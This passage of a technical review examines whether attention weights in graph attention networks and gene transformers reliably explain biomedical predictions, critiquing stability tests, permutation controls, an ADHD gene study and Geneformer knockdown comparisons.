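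The published maps show only coefficients above 0.045 for head 5 and above 0.085 for head 6. About half of all possible connections remained in the graphs, so a region has about 43 neighbours on average, and uniform attention would give each of them a coefficient of 0.023. In a region with 22 or fewer neighbours, uniform attention would give each more than 0.045. Some of the connections shown for head 5 could therefore reflect how few neighbours a region has.

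The sample is small for such fine distinctions. Safai and colleagues balanced the groups by adding 41 artificial controls, made by blending the data of real ones, and set aside about 27 brains for validation. A difference of 0.03 between two heads amounts to about one brain. They added the artificial controls before splitting the data, so a validation control could be partly a copy of training controls. Accuracy was 86% in cross-validation but 73% on a separate test set of 15.

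Attention heads also complicate comparisons between training runs, because they are numbered arbitrarily. The pattern of head 5 might reappear in head 2 after retraining. Researchers would have to match heads by their attention patterns before measuring overlap, or average over heads and accept that opposite preferences can cancel out.

### Different starting values

Malagoli, Hanel and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-aware graph attention networks to explain single-cell chromatin states and gene expression*, measured stability over many training runs. Their method, SEAGALL, classifies single cells by type. Each node is a cell connected to the 15 most similar cells, and its features are gene activity or the accessibility of stretches of DNA. Attention in this graph applies to pairs of cells and cannot rank genes, so they scored the features with GNNExplainer.

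Malagoli and colleagues trained and explained the network 50 times with different random seeds and kept the top 50 features for each cell type from each run. They measured stability as the average overlap between the lists for the same cell type, and they report highly stable features in all ten datasets they tested. Chance could explain very little of this overlap, because there were thousands of features to choose from.

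However, a GAT was not significantly more stable than a graph network without attention in their comparison of architectures, and they chose the GAT on theoretical grounds. The result is therefore evidence that GNNExplainer can give consistent answers on this kind of data, but it does not establish how stable attention coefficients are.

Repeating training with different random seeds tests only one source of variation. One of the datasets, for example, contains blood cells from a single healthy donor. Fifty training runs on those cells can show the effect of the seed, but not whether another person's cells would give the same genes. A patient study needs results that are stable across both seeds and people, and it usually has far fewer patients than a single-cell study has cells.

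GNNExplainer was much less consistent in another experiment. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained GATs and two other types of network to tell apart two kinds of artificial graph. In one kind, edges connect nodes at random, while in the other, new nodes are more likely to attach to well-connected ones, which creates hubs. Each node's features described its position in the graph, such as its degree and how many of its neighbours are connected to each other. The networks classified the graphs perfectly, but the importance GNNExplainer assigned to each feature varied substantially with the random seed, the architecture and settings such as the number of layers.

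The two results are compatible. Degree is enough to separate the two kinds of artificial graph, but the other features carry related information, so networks can reach perfect accuracy by relying on different features. The studies also used different measures. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov looked at importance values for a handful of features, while Malagoli and colleagues averaged the scores over all cells of a type and compared only which features reached the top 50. Averaging removes some noise, and a top-50 list can stay the same while its features' scores change.

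Other explanation methods can also be unstable, so they are not a fixed standard for judging attention. Hu and colleagues cite a benchmark by Kosan and colleagues in which several methods for explaining trained graph networks were often unstable when the graph changed. The SHAP rankings of biomolecules discussed earlier also depended on random initialization. If attention and GNNExplainer disagree after one training run each, either ranking might have differed in another run.

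### Different patients

Cross-validation offers an easy way to vary the patients. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into five parts and train five networks, each time leaving out a different part. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Black Box to Biological Insight*, define stability as the average rank correlation between the resulting rankings:

$$\text{Stability} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{1 \le i < j \le K} \rho_s\left(I^{(i)}, I^{(j)}\right)$$

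Here $K$ is the number of folds, $I^{(i)}$ lists the importance of each pathway in fold $i$, and $\rho_s$ is Spearman's correlation. With five folds, this is an average over ten pairs.

AttentioFuse predicts the stage of lung tumours from gene activity, mutations and changes in gene copy number. Its attention weights apply to these three types of data, and the model is not a GAT. To score a pathway, it adds up SHAP values for the pathway's genes and weights the sums by the attention on each data type. The AttentioFuse paper describes the explanations as coherent across folds, but its main text gives no value for the stability measure.

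Even a high value would reveal little about attention, because the attention scores in the layer that combines the data types are nearly equal. For tumour size in one type of lung cancer, they are 352 for mutations, 356 for copy number and 361 for gene activity. After normalisation, each data type has a weight of about one third, so the pathway ranking depends almost entirely on the SHAP values.

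Accuracy also differs between folds. When predicting spread to the lymph nodes in the same cancer, the version of AttentioFuse used for interpretation was right 73% of the time, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points between folds. Always predicting "no spread" would be right for 66% of the patients. Some of the five networks may therefore have learned nothing useful, and rankings from any such network should not count as evidence for or against a pathway.

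Huang and colleagues also describe a control with shuffled labels, which should reduce accuracy to chance and disrupt the pathway rankings. This control would detect a bias towards large pathways, which can accumulate high scores simply because they contain many genes.

Agreement between folds overstates how well a ranking would hold up in new patients. In five-fold cross-validation, each training set leaves out a different fifth of the patients, so any two training sets share three quarters of their patients. With ten folds, the share is eight ninths. *Interpretable Network-Level Biomarker Discovery for Alzheimer's Stage Assessment* (2026), which used a GAT on recordings of blood oxygen in the front of the brain, combined its folds into "consensus networks". Connections that persist across folds are less likely to depend on a few unusual patients, but all the folds share any bias in how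 the study recruited or measured people.

 

Bootstrap samples vary the patients somewhat more. Researchers draw each sample from the original patients and keep it the same size, but some people appear more than once and others not at all, so two samples share about 63% of their people. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* applied bootstrapping to the top 20 connections for each subtype of depression, using data from 1,604 people. Neither approach replaces a separate cohort, and Chan and colleagues found almost no connections that recurred across separate studies.

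In *Quantifying the Reproducibility of Graph Neural Networks using Multigraph Brain Data*, Gharsallaoui and Rekik (2021) focus on reproducibility. They argue that earlier work concentrated on accuracy and neglected whether the most discriminative features are reproducible. Their framework, RG-Select, produced replicable conclusions across different training strategies and clinical datasets. However, choosing a network for its reproducibility risks favoring one whose feature ranking mostly reflects the structure of the graph.

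### Altered graphs

Gene and brain graphs contain errors and depend on arbitrary choices. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out that researchers can define brain regions and set connection thresholds in many ways, and that testing these options against the outcome inflates apparent performance. Safai and colleagues suggest studying how the threshold affects attention coefficients.

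Some changes follow from the softmax. In the earlier worked example, gene A gave weights of 0.693, 0.255 and 0.052 to genes B, C and D. If we add a fourth neighbour with the same raw score as B, the weights of the original three fall to 0.409, 0.151 and 0.030. Their order stays the same because the raw score of each first-layer edge depends only on the two genes the edge connects. But in a ranking of all edges, the edge to C could drop below edges elsewhere whose weights have not changed.

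Hu and colleagues tried to make attention more resistant to such changes. Their method, FGAI, replaces a trained network's attention $\alpha$ with a new version $\tilde{\alpha}$ that should meet four conditions:

- The top-k edges of $\tilde{\alpha}$ largely match those of $\alpha$.
- The top-k edges of $\tilde{\alpha}$ stay largely the same after any small disturbance $\rho$ to the weights.
- The predictions made with $\tilde{\alpha}$ are close to those made with $\alpha$.
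- The predictions made with $\tilde{\alpha}$ change little after any small disturbance $\delta$ to the weights.

None of FGAI's conditions requires the prediction to depend on the top-k edges, so FGAI is only as faithful as the original attention. In the experiments, $k$ was about half the number of edges, so even two random rankings would have a top-k overlap of about 0.5.

The training objective has one term for each condition:

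$$\min_{\tilde{\alpha}}\; D(\hat{y}_{\tilde{\alpha}}, \hat{y}_{\alpha}) + \lambda_1 L_k(\alpha, \tilde{\alpha}) + \lambda_2 \max_{\delta} D(\hat{y}_{\tilde{\alpha}}, \hat{y}_{\tilde{\alpha}+\delta}) + \lambda_3 \max_{\rho} L_k(\tilde{\alpha}, \tilde{\alpha}+\rho)$$

$D$ measures the difference between two sets of predictions, and the $\lambda$ values set each term's importance. Top-k overlap changes in jumps, so training cannot use it directly. $L_k$ instead measures how much the weights of the top-k edges differ.

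The last term is meant to stabilise the explanation, but as printed it cannot influence training. The weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ and $\tilde{\alpha}+\rho$ differ by $\rho$, so the largest possible value of $L_k$ is the maximum size of $\rho$ divided by $k$, which does not depend on $\tilde{\alpha}$.

To test FGAI, Hu and colleagues added 20 nodes and 20 random edges to several graphs, and chose the new nodes' features to disrupt the network as much as possible. The table shows the results for Amazon-Photo, a graph of 7,650 products. It includes two existing defences. Layer normalisation rescales the features inside the network, and adversarial training exposes the network to such attacks while it learns. The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attention weights before and after the attack, divided by the number of edges.

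| Network and defence | F1 before attack | F1 after attack | Change in attention (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, no defence | 0.821 | 0.236 | 6.67 |
| GAT, layer normalisation | 0.443 | 0.439 | 1.45 |
| GAT, adversarial training | 0.845 | 0.823 | 1.46 |
| GAT, FGAI | 0.867 | 0.864 | 1.38 |
| GATv2, no defence | 0.801 | 0.366 | 8.77 |
| GATv2, layer normalisation | 0.411 | 0.409 | 2.56 |
| GATv2, adversarial training | 0.884 | 0.875 | 1.43 |
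| GATv2, FGAI | 0.816 | 0.825 | 1.37 |

FGAI prevented the collapse, but so did adversarial training, which also gave GATv2 a higher F1 score. Hu and colleagues retrained FGAI on this graph with only one of the three $\lambda$ terms at a time. The GAT resisted the attack whichever term they kept, so the resistance does not seem to depend on the term for stable explanations.

The experiment does not isolate unstable explanations, because the undefended networks' predictions collapsed along with their attention. A faithful explanation should change when the prediction does. A better test would measure how much attention changed only for nodes whose predictions stayed the same.

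The 58-point fall in F1 score is also hard to explain. The paper describes the GAT for this graph as having one layer, in which a new node can affect only the nodes attached to it. Even if each of the 20 new nodes had 20 edges, they could reach at most 400 products, or about 5% of the graph. The network may have had another output layer that spread the effect to more nodes, or the attack may have affected the whole graph in some other way.

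Hu and colleagues also removed edges in order of attention. On the intact graph, they tracked the share of products the GAT had originally classified correctly that it still got right. This share fell by about 13 percentage points with each further 10% of edges removed when they started with the highest attention, and by about 4 points when they started with the lowest. This suggests that the original attention helped identify which edges mattered. Degree may explain part of the difference, since nodes with few neighbours give each one a large weight and are affected most by losing one. After the attack, removing the edges with the least attention made the undefended GAT more accurate.

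This attack is a worst case, because errors in a gene database are not designed to mislead a network. A more relevant test for a medical study would be to delete a random 5% of the interactions, use a different interaction database, or raise the correlation threshold for brain connections from 0.2 to 0.25, then compare the rankings.

### Stable but uninformative, unstable but correct

Attention can be stable even when the model is inaccurate or the attention is uninformative. The layer-normalised GAT's attention and predictions hardly changed under attack, but it classified fewer than half of the products correctly. Uniform attention is identical in every training run, but it contains no information about the disease.

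Malagoli and colleagues use a second measure, specificity, that helps to detect such rankings. It is 1 minus the average overlap between the top-50 lists for different cell types. A method that returned the same 50 genes for every cell type would have perfect stability and a specificity of 0. A disease study could make a similar comparison by training the same network on the same graph to predict something unrelated to the disease, such as patients' sex. If the same genes ranked highest, their rank would probably reflect the graph.

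An unstable ranking can still be correct. Suppose 20 pairs of genes matter in a disease, and the two genes in each pair have almost the same activity. If each training run puts one gene from each pair into its top 20 at random, two runs will share ten genes on average, an overlap of 0.5, even though both include a gene from every pair. With groups of five interchangeable genes instead of pairs, the overlap would fall to 0.2, and accuracy might not change.

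A GAT limits this effect in its first layer because it applies the same $W$ and $a$ to every gene, so two genes with identical features get identical weights from any neighbour they share. If their features differ slightly, their weights are still close, and a small change in training can reverse their order. Such a change can also reorder genes with close scores, like those at the top of the autism ranking by Kelly and colleagues.

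Researchers often cannot use accuracy to choose between competing rankings either. *A comprehensive benchmark of graph neural networks* (Mhanna, Achard and colleagues, 2026) compared graph networks with simpler methods on brain scans and found no statistically significant differences in performance on ABIDE or on a collection of ADHD scans. If such different models predict equally well, many different sets of attention weights may too.

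One remedy for correlated genes is to group them before training and measure how often the same groups rank highest. This would give an overlap of 100% in the example with 20 pairs. But grouping raises the overlap expected by chance. Two random top-20 lists share 7% of their entries on average when drawn from 300 genes, and 13% when drawn from 150 pairs.

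## Patient cohorts where attention was checked against other measures

Few patient studies run several such tests on the same network. Ali did so with data from 76 people, using RNA in their blood to measure how active each gene was. Thirty-nine of them have ADHD, and the group includes 16 pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has it.

### What changed when Ali removed leakage

Cross-validation exaggerates accuracy if information about the held-out people leaks into training, so Ali kept both twins of a pair in the same fold, since a network trained on one twin could recognise the other. Within each fold, Ali used only the training participants to choose the 300 genes with the most variable activity and to calculate their correlations. Ali joined two genes with an edge if their correlation was at least 0.6 in absolute value, or if the STRING database listed a sufficiently reliable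 interaction between their proteins. The graphs had about 2,900 to 5,500 edges, so a gene had 19 to 37 connections on average.

An earlier version of the analysis lacked these safeguards and also treated RNA variants of the same gene as separate genes. In that version, attention linked five candidate genes from the literature in at least four of the five folds. Setting any of them to zero and retraining lowered the AUROC considerably. After the corrections, only one of the five, *RSAD2*, remained in the attention network. It appeared in two folds with a single connection, and setting it to zero now raised the AUROC. Overall accuracy changed much less than the list of genes did. The original ranking had been stable across folds, had agreed with the literature and had passed a removal test, so none of these checks protects against leakage.

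### Accuracy compared with shuffled diagnoses

Ali divided the participants into folds in 20 ways. The GAT had a mean AUROC of 0.624, compared with 0.599 for a similar network without attention, and did better in 13 of the 20 divisions. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the p-value is probably too low because the 20 divisions reuse the same 76 people. Attention looked much more useful in the single division that Ali had chosen in advance, where the GAT scored 0.67, the network without attention 0.57, and five standard methods between 0.37 and 0.53.

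The label-permutation test was less encouraging. Ali kept the folds, genes and graphs fixed, shuffled the diagnoses 150 times and retrained the GAT each time. Shuffling removes any real link between the diagnoses and the data, yet the retrained networks still had a mean AUROC of 0.613. Networks trained on the real diagnoses averaged 0.644, and about a third of the shuffled runs did at least that well (p = 0.327).

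The shuffled runs probably beat 0.5 because of how Ali chose the final network. Ali measured the AUROC on the held-out fold after each epoch, or pass through the training data, then kept the network from the best epoch and reported its AUROC. A fold contains only about 15 people, and with seven patients and eight controls, the AUROC of a useless network varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Keeping the better of two independent results would raise the average to 0.59, and keeping the best of three would raise it to 0.63. Networks from neighbouring epochs are similar, so a whole training run may amount to only a few independent tries, but that is enough to explain 0.613. Ali lists this as the study's main limitation. The permutation test is still a fair comparison, because the real and shuffled runs had the same advantage.

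The test does not establish that blood contains no signal for ADHD, because the sample was small. To estimate how many people a study would need, Ali converted the AUROC of 0.624 into a standardised difference between the groups:

$$d = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.624) \approx 0.45$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. By a standard formula, a study needs about 159 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. With 76 participants, the chance is about 49%.

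The estimate of 159 participants is probably much too low, because it was calculated as if the whole distance from 0.5 to 0.624 were signal. In the permutation test, choosing the best epoch seems to have added about 0.113 to the AUROC of networks that had nothing to learn. If it added as much to the real result of 0.644, the true value would be 0.531, and the same formulas would give about 2,600 participants. This calculation is rough, because the bias may be smaller when there is a real signal, but it shows that the estimate depends strongly on the baseline.

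### Three rankings of the same genes

Ali scored 475 genes by attention, permutation importance and SHAP, and averaged each score over the folds. The attention score is the mean coefficient over all of a gene's edges and all participants. Permutation importance is the fall in AUROC after shuffling the gene's activity among the held-out participants.

| Pair of rankings | Rank correlation over 475 genes | Genes shared by the top-20 lists |
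|---|---|---|
| Attention and permutation importance | −0.35 | 0 |
| Attention and SHAP | −0.22 | 0 |
| Permutation importance and SHAP | 0.27 | 2 |

Ali considers the negative correlations the study's most important finding. Ali thinks genes with high attention are at most hypotheses until another kind of evidence supports them.

The lack of overlap between the top-20 lists is weak evidence, because two random 20-gene lists drawn from 475 genes share 0.84 genes on average, and about 42% of such pairs share none. The overlap of two genes between permutation importance and SHAP (*SMARCA4* and *SNORD12*) is also unremarkable, since about one in five random pairs of lists would share at least two.

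Ali also reports stronger negative correlations for each method's top 100 genes, of −0.57 between attention and permutation importance and −0.41 between attention and SHAP. The way the genes were selected could be enough to produce these correlations. If Ali included every gene in either top 100, most of the genes are there because one method ranked them high, and the other method will usually have ranked them lower. Two unrelated rankings of 475 genes would then have a correlation of about −0.58 among the selected genes.

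This problem does not affect the correlations over all 475 genes. Their p-values are below 0.0001, but that assumes the genes are independent. A single pattern explains 52.5% of the variation in gene activity among participants, so many genes rise and fall together. A correlation of −0.22 is significant at the 5% level only with about 80 or more independent genes.

If the negative correlations are real, the number of connections may explain them. This is an inference, although Ali also mentions graph connectivity as a possible cause. Suppose attention is uniform, and compare two genes whose neighbours all have 20 connections each:

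| | Gene with 40 neighbours | Gene with 5 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient it gives each neighbour | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| Coefficient it receives from each neighbour | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mean over its edges | 0.0375 | 0.125 |
| Total it receives | 2 | 0.25 |

Ali's attention score corresponds to the third row, which is higher for the gene with few connections. But the network averages all genes before it classifies a person, so a gene's effect on the output depends more on the total in the last row. Changing the well-connected gene would move the output more and so give that gene a higher SHAP value. Its permutation importance would probably be higher too, even without a real signal, because Ali kept the epoch that did best on the held-out people. That epoch did best partly by luck, and shuffling an influential gene would tend to undo the lucky part of the epoch's performance. Correlating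 all three scores with degree would test this explanation.

Ali also suggests that attention tracked a technical factor, such as the total amount of RNA in a sample. The activity of several genes that attention highlighted correlated with markers of many unrelated types of blood cell, as would be expected if such a factor were involved. But Ali picked those genes by the difference in attention between patients and controls, whereas the negative correlations used mean attention, so this finding explains them only indirectly.

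Ordinary statistical tests also found no gene whose activity differed significantly between people with and without ADHD after correction for multiple testing, whether Ali analysed all 76 people, the 44 who were not twins, or the 16 twin pairs. The twin comparison controls for genes, age and sex, but with 16 pairs it can detect only large differences. Pathway analysis found no pathways for attention or permutation importance, and three for SHAP at a lenient threshold.

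The data themselves seem sound. For example, a set of immune genes known to act together in blood had a mean correlation of about 0.8, so the measurements captured real biology.

### Importance scores from models without signal

No method can identify disease genes from a network that has not learned to distinguish patients from controls. None of the analyses in the ADHD study found real disease genes, so the study cannot show that attention overlooks them. An importance score may still describe what the network does, and some methods do this better than others.

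In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) use a simulation to show that a model can rely on features that don't help it predict new data. They trained a model on 20 random features to predict a target unrelated to any of them. Because the training set was small, the model overfitted to accidental patterns. SHAP identified the features the model used, but permutation importance on new data showed that none of them helped it predict. Both results were correct, because SHAP measures what the model relies on, while permutation importance measures what improves its accuracy.

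This may be one reason why SHAP and permutation importance agreed so little in the ADHD study. The negative correlation between mean attention and SHAP is some evidence that attention did not reflect what the networks used, whether or not they had learned anything about ADHD. The negative correlation with permutation importance is stronger but harder to interpret. In a network that has learned nothing about ADHD, every gene's true permutation importance is close to zero, so estimates from about 15 people are mostly noise. Comparing the rankings separately within each fold would test faithfulness better, because the five networks may have relied on different genes.

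A model with poor accuracy can still rank features usefully. Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024), in *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, lowered the accuracy of random forests by removing either features or samples, then checked whether the ranking of features changed. On artificial data with 20 independent features, removing features left the order of the rest intact even when the AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.7. Removing samples disrupted the order, especially once the AUROC fell below about 0.8. A forest trained on ten samples had a higher AUROC than one trained on ten features (0.68 versus 0.62), but its ranking was much less reliable.

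Across six medical datasets, the two methods differed significantly in only two, and in opposite directions. Removing correlated features generally made the results more like those on the artificial data. These findings give little reason for more confidence in the ADHD study. Blood may lack some of the relevant information, but each network was also trained on only about 60 people, with 300 candidate genes.

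In *Needle-Free Bedside and Anthropometric Measures Show Weak Discrimination* (2026), researchers used a model to try to predict blood markers from body measurements and simple physical tests in Mexican adults. The model's AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.56 for the individual markers, and the researchers warn against treating its SHAP values as evidence of stable relationships.

### Attention compared with itself in Alzheimer's disease

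*Interpretable Network-Level Biomarker Discovery for Alzheimer's Stage Assessment* reports a much better match between attention and another measure. The study covered 19 people with Alzheimer's disease, 37 with mild cognitive impairment and 27 healthy people. The researchers tracked blood oxygen in the front of the brain with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the forehead. Each of the 48 measurement channels was a node, and an edge joined two channels if the irregularity of their signals rose and fell together.

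The researchers compared a map of attention differences between groups with a statistical analysis of each edge. The two matched best when comparing people with mild impairment to healthy controls, where all ten top edges had lower values in the impaired group. The match was weaker in the comparisons involving Alzheimer's disease, which the researchers attribute to greater differences among those patients.

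But the statistical analysis was not an independent measure. For the GAT, the researchers defined an edge's importance $\phi$ as its attention coefficient averaged over heads, and then tested whether $\phi$ differed between groups. Their main test was Welch's t-test:

$$t = \frac{\bar{\phi}_1 - \bar{\phi}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

The numerator is the difference in mean attention, which the attention map also shows. The denominator adjusts for the variation $s$ within each group and the group sizes $n$. The two analyses are therefore almost certain to agree when this variation is similar for all edges. They diverge when some edges vary much more than others, which could explain the poorer match for Alzheimer's disease.

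The p-values are also difficult to interpret, because their significance depends on how many of the 1,128 possible pairs of the 48 channels the researchers tested. For mild impairment against controls, the top ten edges had p-values from 0.001 to 0.014. Chance alone would produce about ten values that low in 700 tests, but on average fewer than one in 50 tests.

A better comparison would test whether the original correlations between channels differ between the groups, without using the network. Even then, agreement between the test and the network would not be independent confirmation if both used data from the same people. If the 27 controls happened to have unusually strong coordination between two channels, it would show up in both results. So would differences caused by age. The average age was 66 for the controls, 72 for people with mild impairment and 78 for those with Alzheimer's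 disease. The researchers found no significant correlation between age and their irregularity measures, but age could still affect how channels vary together.

The study's deletion test is better evidence for attention. Removing the 10% of edges with the most attention lowered the F1 score by 0.231, while removing the same number of random edges lowered it by 0.026 on average. This suggests the network's predictions depended on the edges with high attention. But degree may again explain part of the difference, so deleting random edges from the same channels would be a fairer comparison.

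This result does not contradict the ADHD study, because it concerns single edges rather than averages over all the edges of a gene. The networks may also differ in how much they learned. The fNIRS network had an F1 score of 0.846, but the researchers chose it from up to 144 combinations of network type, edge definition, oxygen signal and node features. If they compared these combinations on the same folds they used to report accuracy, the score is probably too high, as with Ali's choice of epoch.

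The ranking of edges also varied between folds. On average, the lists from two folds had a Jaccard index of 0.104, so they shared about 19% of their edges. If each list contained the top 10% of edges, chance would give an index of about 0.05. The researchers repeated the training and ranking 5,000 times with shuffled diagnoses and found that edges recurred in at least three folds more often than chance would explain. Few studies test the ranking itself this way. However, the test cannot separate disease from age, because shuffling the diagnoses also breaks their link with age.

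### Larger cohorts without graphs

Studies of medical records have much larger samples. They do not use GATs, but they can show whether attention agrees with other measures when a model predicts well. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*, trained four attention models to identify diabetes in survey data from 33,065 Koreans. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.948 to 0.976. The researchers included fasting blood glucose among the inputs because doctors use it to diagnose diabetes.

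Glucose was not among the six variables with the most attention in any of the four models. The top-six lists included amount of walking, influenza vaccination and home ownership. When Kim and colleagues compared people with and without diabetes one variable at a time, the largest differences were in age, fasting glucose and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. Across all variables, attention was not significantly related to the size of these differences.

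The mismatch shows that high accuracy does not guarantee a medically sensible attention ranking, but Kim and colleagues' handling of missing data may have contributed to the mismatch. They scaled ordinary values to between 0 and 1 and replaced missing ones with 99,999. The models multiply each input by its attention weight, so a missing value with a weight of 0.001 contributes about 100, while an ordinary value with a weight of 0.5 contributes at most 0.5. The weights alone are therefore a poor measure of importance. The comparison measure is also flawed, because its top six inputs included two of the survey's sampling weights, which have nothing to do with health.

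Two of the models, which Kim and colleagues had designed to account for uncertainty in the weights, are further examples of stable but uninformative attention. Their attention rankings correlated at 0.99 and 0.66 on average between training folds, compared with 0.01 and 0.10 for the other two models. But the two more stable models spread their attention almost evenly over the variables.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness directly in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. They used hospital records to predict death, length of stay and a dangerous complication of diabetes, with about 138,000 to 221,000 patients or samples per task. They scored each explanation method by combining the two erasure tests described earlier.

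The attention method in this comparison multiplies the attention weights by their gradients before combining them across layers, so unlike raw attention, it accounts for how the output responds to each weight. Across six combinations of model and task, it scored higher than integrated gradients in four, SHAP in five, and random rankings in all six. It was also about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. Fan and colleagues did not test raw attention weights, so the result supports using attention as part of an attribution method but does not support ranking features by the weights alone. The method did worst on a model that predicted length of stay with 24% accuracy, compared with about 58% for the other two models on the same task.

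## Gene-perturbation experiments as a test of attention between genes

Patient data can show that a gene's activity differs between sick and healthy people, but not what changing that activity would do. Researchers can test this in cells by switching off one gene and measuring how the others respond. If attention between two genes reflects regulation, it should help predict these responses.

### What a knockdown adds to patient data

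In CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), a short guide molecule leads a protein to one gene, and the protein blocks that gene's activity. Biologists call this a knockdown. CRISPR activation (CRISPRa) raises the gene's activity instead. In a large screen, researchers distribute guides for hundreds or thousands of genes among the cells in a dish. They sequence each cell's RNA, which shows which guide the cell received and how active its other genes are.

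The guides reach the cells more or less at random, so cells with different guides should otherwise be alike. Age, medication and the mix of cell types can explain differences between blood samples like those Ali used to study ADHD, but not differences between these cells. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* (Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim, 2026) places an observed association and an effect confirmed by intervention at different levels of evidence. Knockdowns in a cancer cell line can test whether one gene affects another, but a link to a disease needs further evidence because cells in a dish may not behave as they would in a patient.

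### Attention when every gene is connected

*Deciphering driver regulators of cell fate decisions from single-cell transcriptomics data* starts from a network of known gene interactions and uses graph attention to infer which genes regulate which as a type of cell develops. The most detailed comparison of attention with gene knockdowns, however, used transformers.

A transformer over genes amounts to a graph in which every gene is connected to every other. Its attention works as in a GAT, except that the raw score comes from a different formula:

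$$e_{ij} = \frac{(W_q h_i) \cdot (W_k h_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

$W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned matrices, and $d$ is the number of entries in each vector they produce. The score depends on the combination of the two genes, so different genes can rank the same neighbours differently, as in GATv2. All genes in a cell also have the same number of neighbours, so uniform attention would not favour any of them. However, each gene's features can contain information from all the others after one layer, and the text experiments suggest that this mixing makes attention less reliable.

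Geneformer and scGPT are the two most widely cited transformers of this kind. Each learned from about 30 million cells without diagnosis labels. Results for these models may not apply to a GAT trained on a few hundred patients, but the models had far more data to learn gene interactions from.

### Predicting which genes respond

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, compared attention with existing knockdown data. The main test used Geneformer, which has 18 layers with 18 heads each, and K562 cells, a line from a leukaemia patient. Kendiukhov chose layer 13 in advance because it best matched known regulation in brain tissue, and averaged the attention between genes over that layer's heads and over 2,000 untreated cells. For each of 280 knockdowns, Kendiukhov then ranked about 2,000 genes by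 their attention score with the silenced gene and calculated the AUROC for identifying the genes that responded.

The table also includes a second cell line, RPE1, which comes from the retina. Its attention scores are from layer 15.

| Score used to rank the genes | AUROC in K562 cells | AUROC in RPE1 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| Correlation of activity in untreated cells | 0.703 | 0.658 |
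| Share of cells in which the gene is undetected | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Gene's mean activity | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gene's variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| The last three combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to these three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

In K562 cells, a model trained on millions of cells did no better than a simple correlation calculated from one dataset. Ranking genes by variance alone did much better than either, although it gives the same list for every knockdown. This can work because genes with variable activity are more likely to change detectably, whatever the cause. Many knockdowns may also set off the same general stress response.

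Kendiukhov tested whether attention carries information specific to each knockdown by adding it to a prediction from the three gene-level features. Attention did not improve the prediction across 559,720 pairs of a knockdown and a possible target. More flexible models and other measures of accuracy gave nearly the same result.

In another test, Kendiukhov matched each gene that responded with five non-responding genes of similar mean activity, variance and detection. Attention still had an AUROC of 0.609 in K562 cells, compared with 0.574 for correlation, so it may contain a little specific information. Attention again added nothing to the gene-level features, but that calculation pooled all the knockdowns, which could hide a weak signal if attention scores are generally higher for some silenced genes than for others.

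The July journal version, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026), added a simulation to check that the method can detect regulation at all. When there were real links between the simulated genes, adding the pairwise scores raised the AUROC by between 0.45 and 0.52. But the simulated genes had been rescaled so that variance was useless for prediction. The simulation therefore shows that the method can detect a strong signal when there is no competing predictor, which is easier than detecting a small addition to an AUROC of 0.895.

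### A confidence interval that does not fit

Both versions of the study also report that attention outperformed correlation in K562 cells by 0.060 (95% confidence interval 0.040 to 0.080). This seems to contradict the finding of no difference. The difference at layer 13 is 0.704 − 0.703 = 0.001, far outside that interval, so the two figures cannot come from the same comparison.

A different layer does not explain the interval either. Layer 15 was the best in the main analysis, with an AUROC of 0.743 and an advantage of 0.040. The supplement gives a separate interval for that advantage, from 0.018 to 0.062. No layer in the main analysis has an advantage of 0.060 or more. The supplement also contains a third set of results, for 269 of the knockdowns, in which layer 14 has an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.706 for correlation. The unexplained interval may therefore come from a different run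 or a different way of calculating the scores, but neither version gives its source.

The result for layer 13 is the safest to use because Kendiukhov chose that layer before looking at the knockdowns. Layer 15 may have a small real advantage in these cells. But in a CRISPRa dataset with 77 genes, attention was clearly worse than correlation (0.55 against 0.65).

### Why attention did better in retinal cells

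The RPE1 result is stronger evidence for attention because it rests on more than 1,100 perturbed genes. Kendiukhov reports that attention had an advantage over correlation at every layer tested. The advantage was 0.036 at layer 13, 0.090 at layer 15 and 0.118 at layer 6.

How attention compares with correlation also depends on which genes the ranking includes. For what appear to be 418 of the same knockdowns, attention was slightly worse than correlation when the ranking covered 3,309 genes (0.699 against 0.723), but much better when it covered only the 2,000 most variable genes (0.762 against 0.593).

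Kendiukhov argues that attention outperformed correlation because it gives higher scores to genes that respond easily to perturbation, and two results support this. Variance alone again did better than attention, and after matching on the gene-level features, attention and correlation were almost equal, at 0.568 and 0.561. Outperforming correlation is therefore weak evidence that attention scores reflect gene regulation.

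### Disabling the heads that match known regulation

Kendiukhov also tested whether particular attention heads matter, first ranking Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched TRRUST, a database of regulatory genes and their known targets. Kendiukhov then disabled groups of heads and recalculated the AUROC for knockdown responses in K562 cells.

| Heads disabled | AUROC | Significant change |
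|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | |
| 20 that best match TRRUST | 0.703 | No |
| 50 that best match TRRUST | 0.701 | No |
| 20 at random | 0.697 | Yes |
| 50 at random | 0.704 | No |

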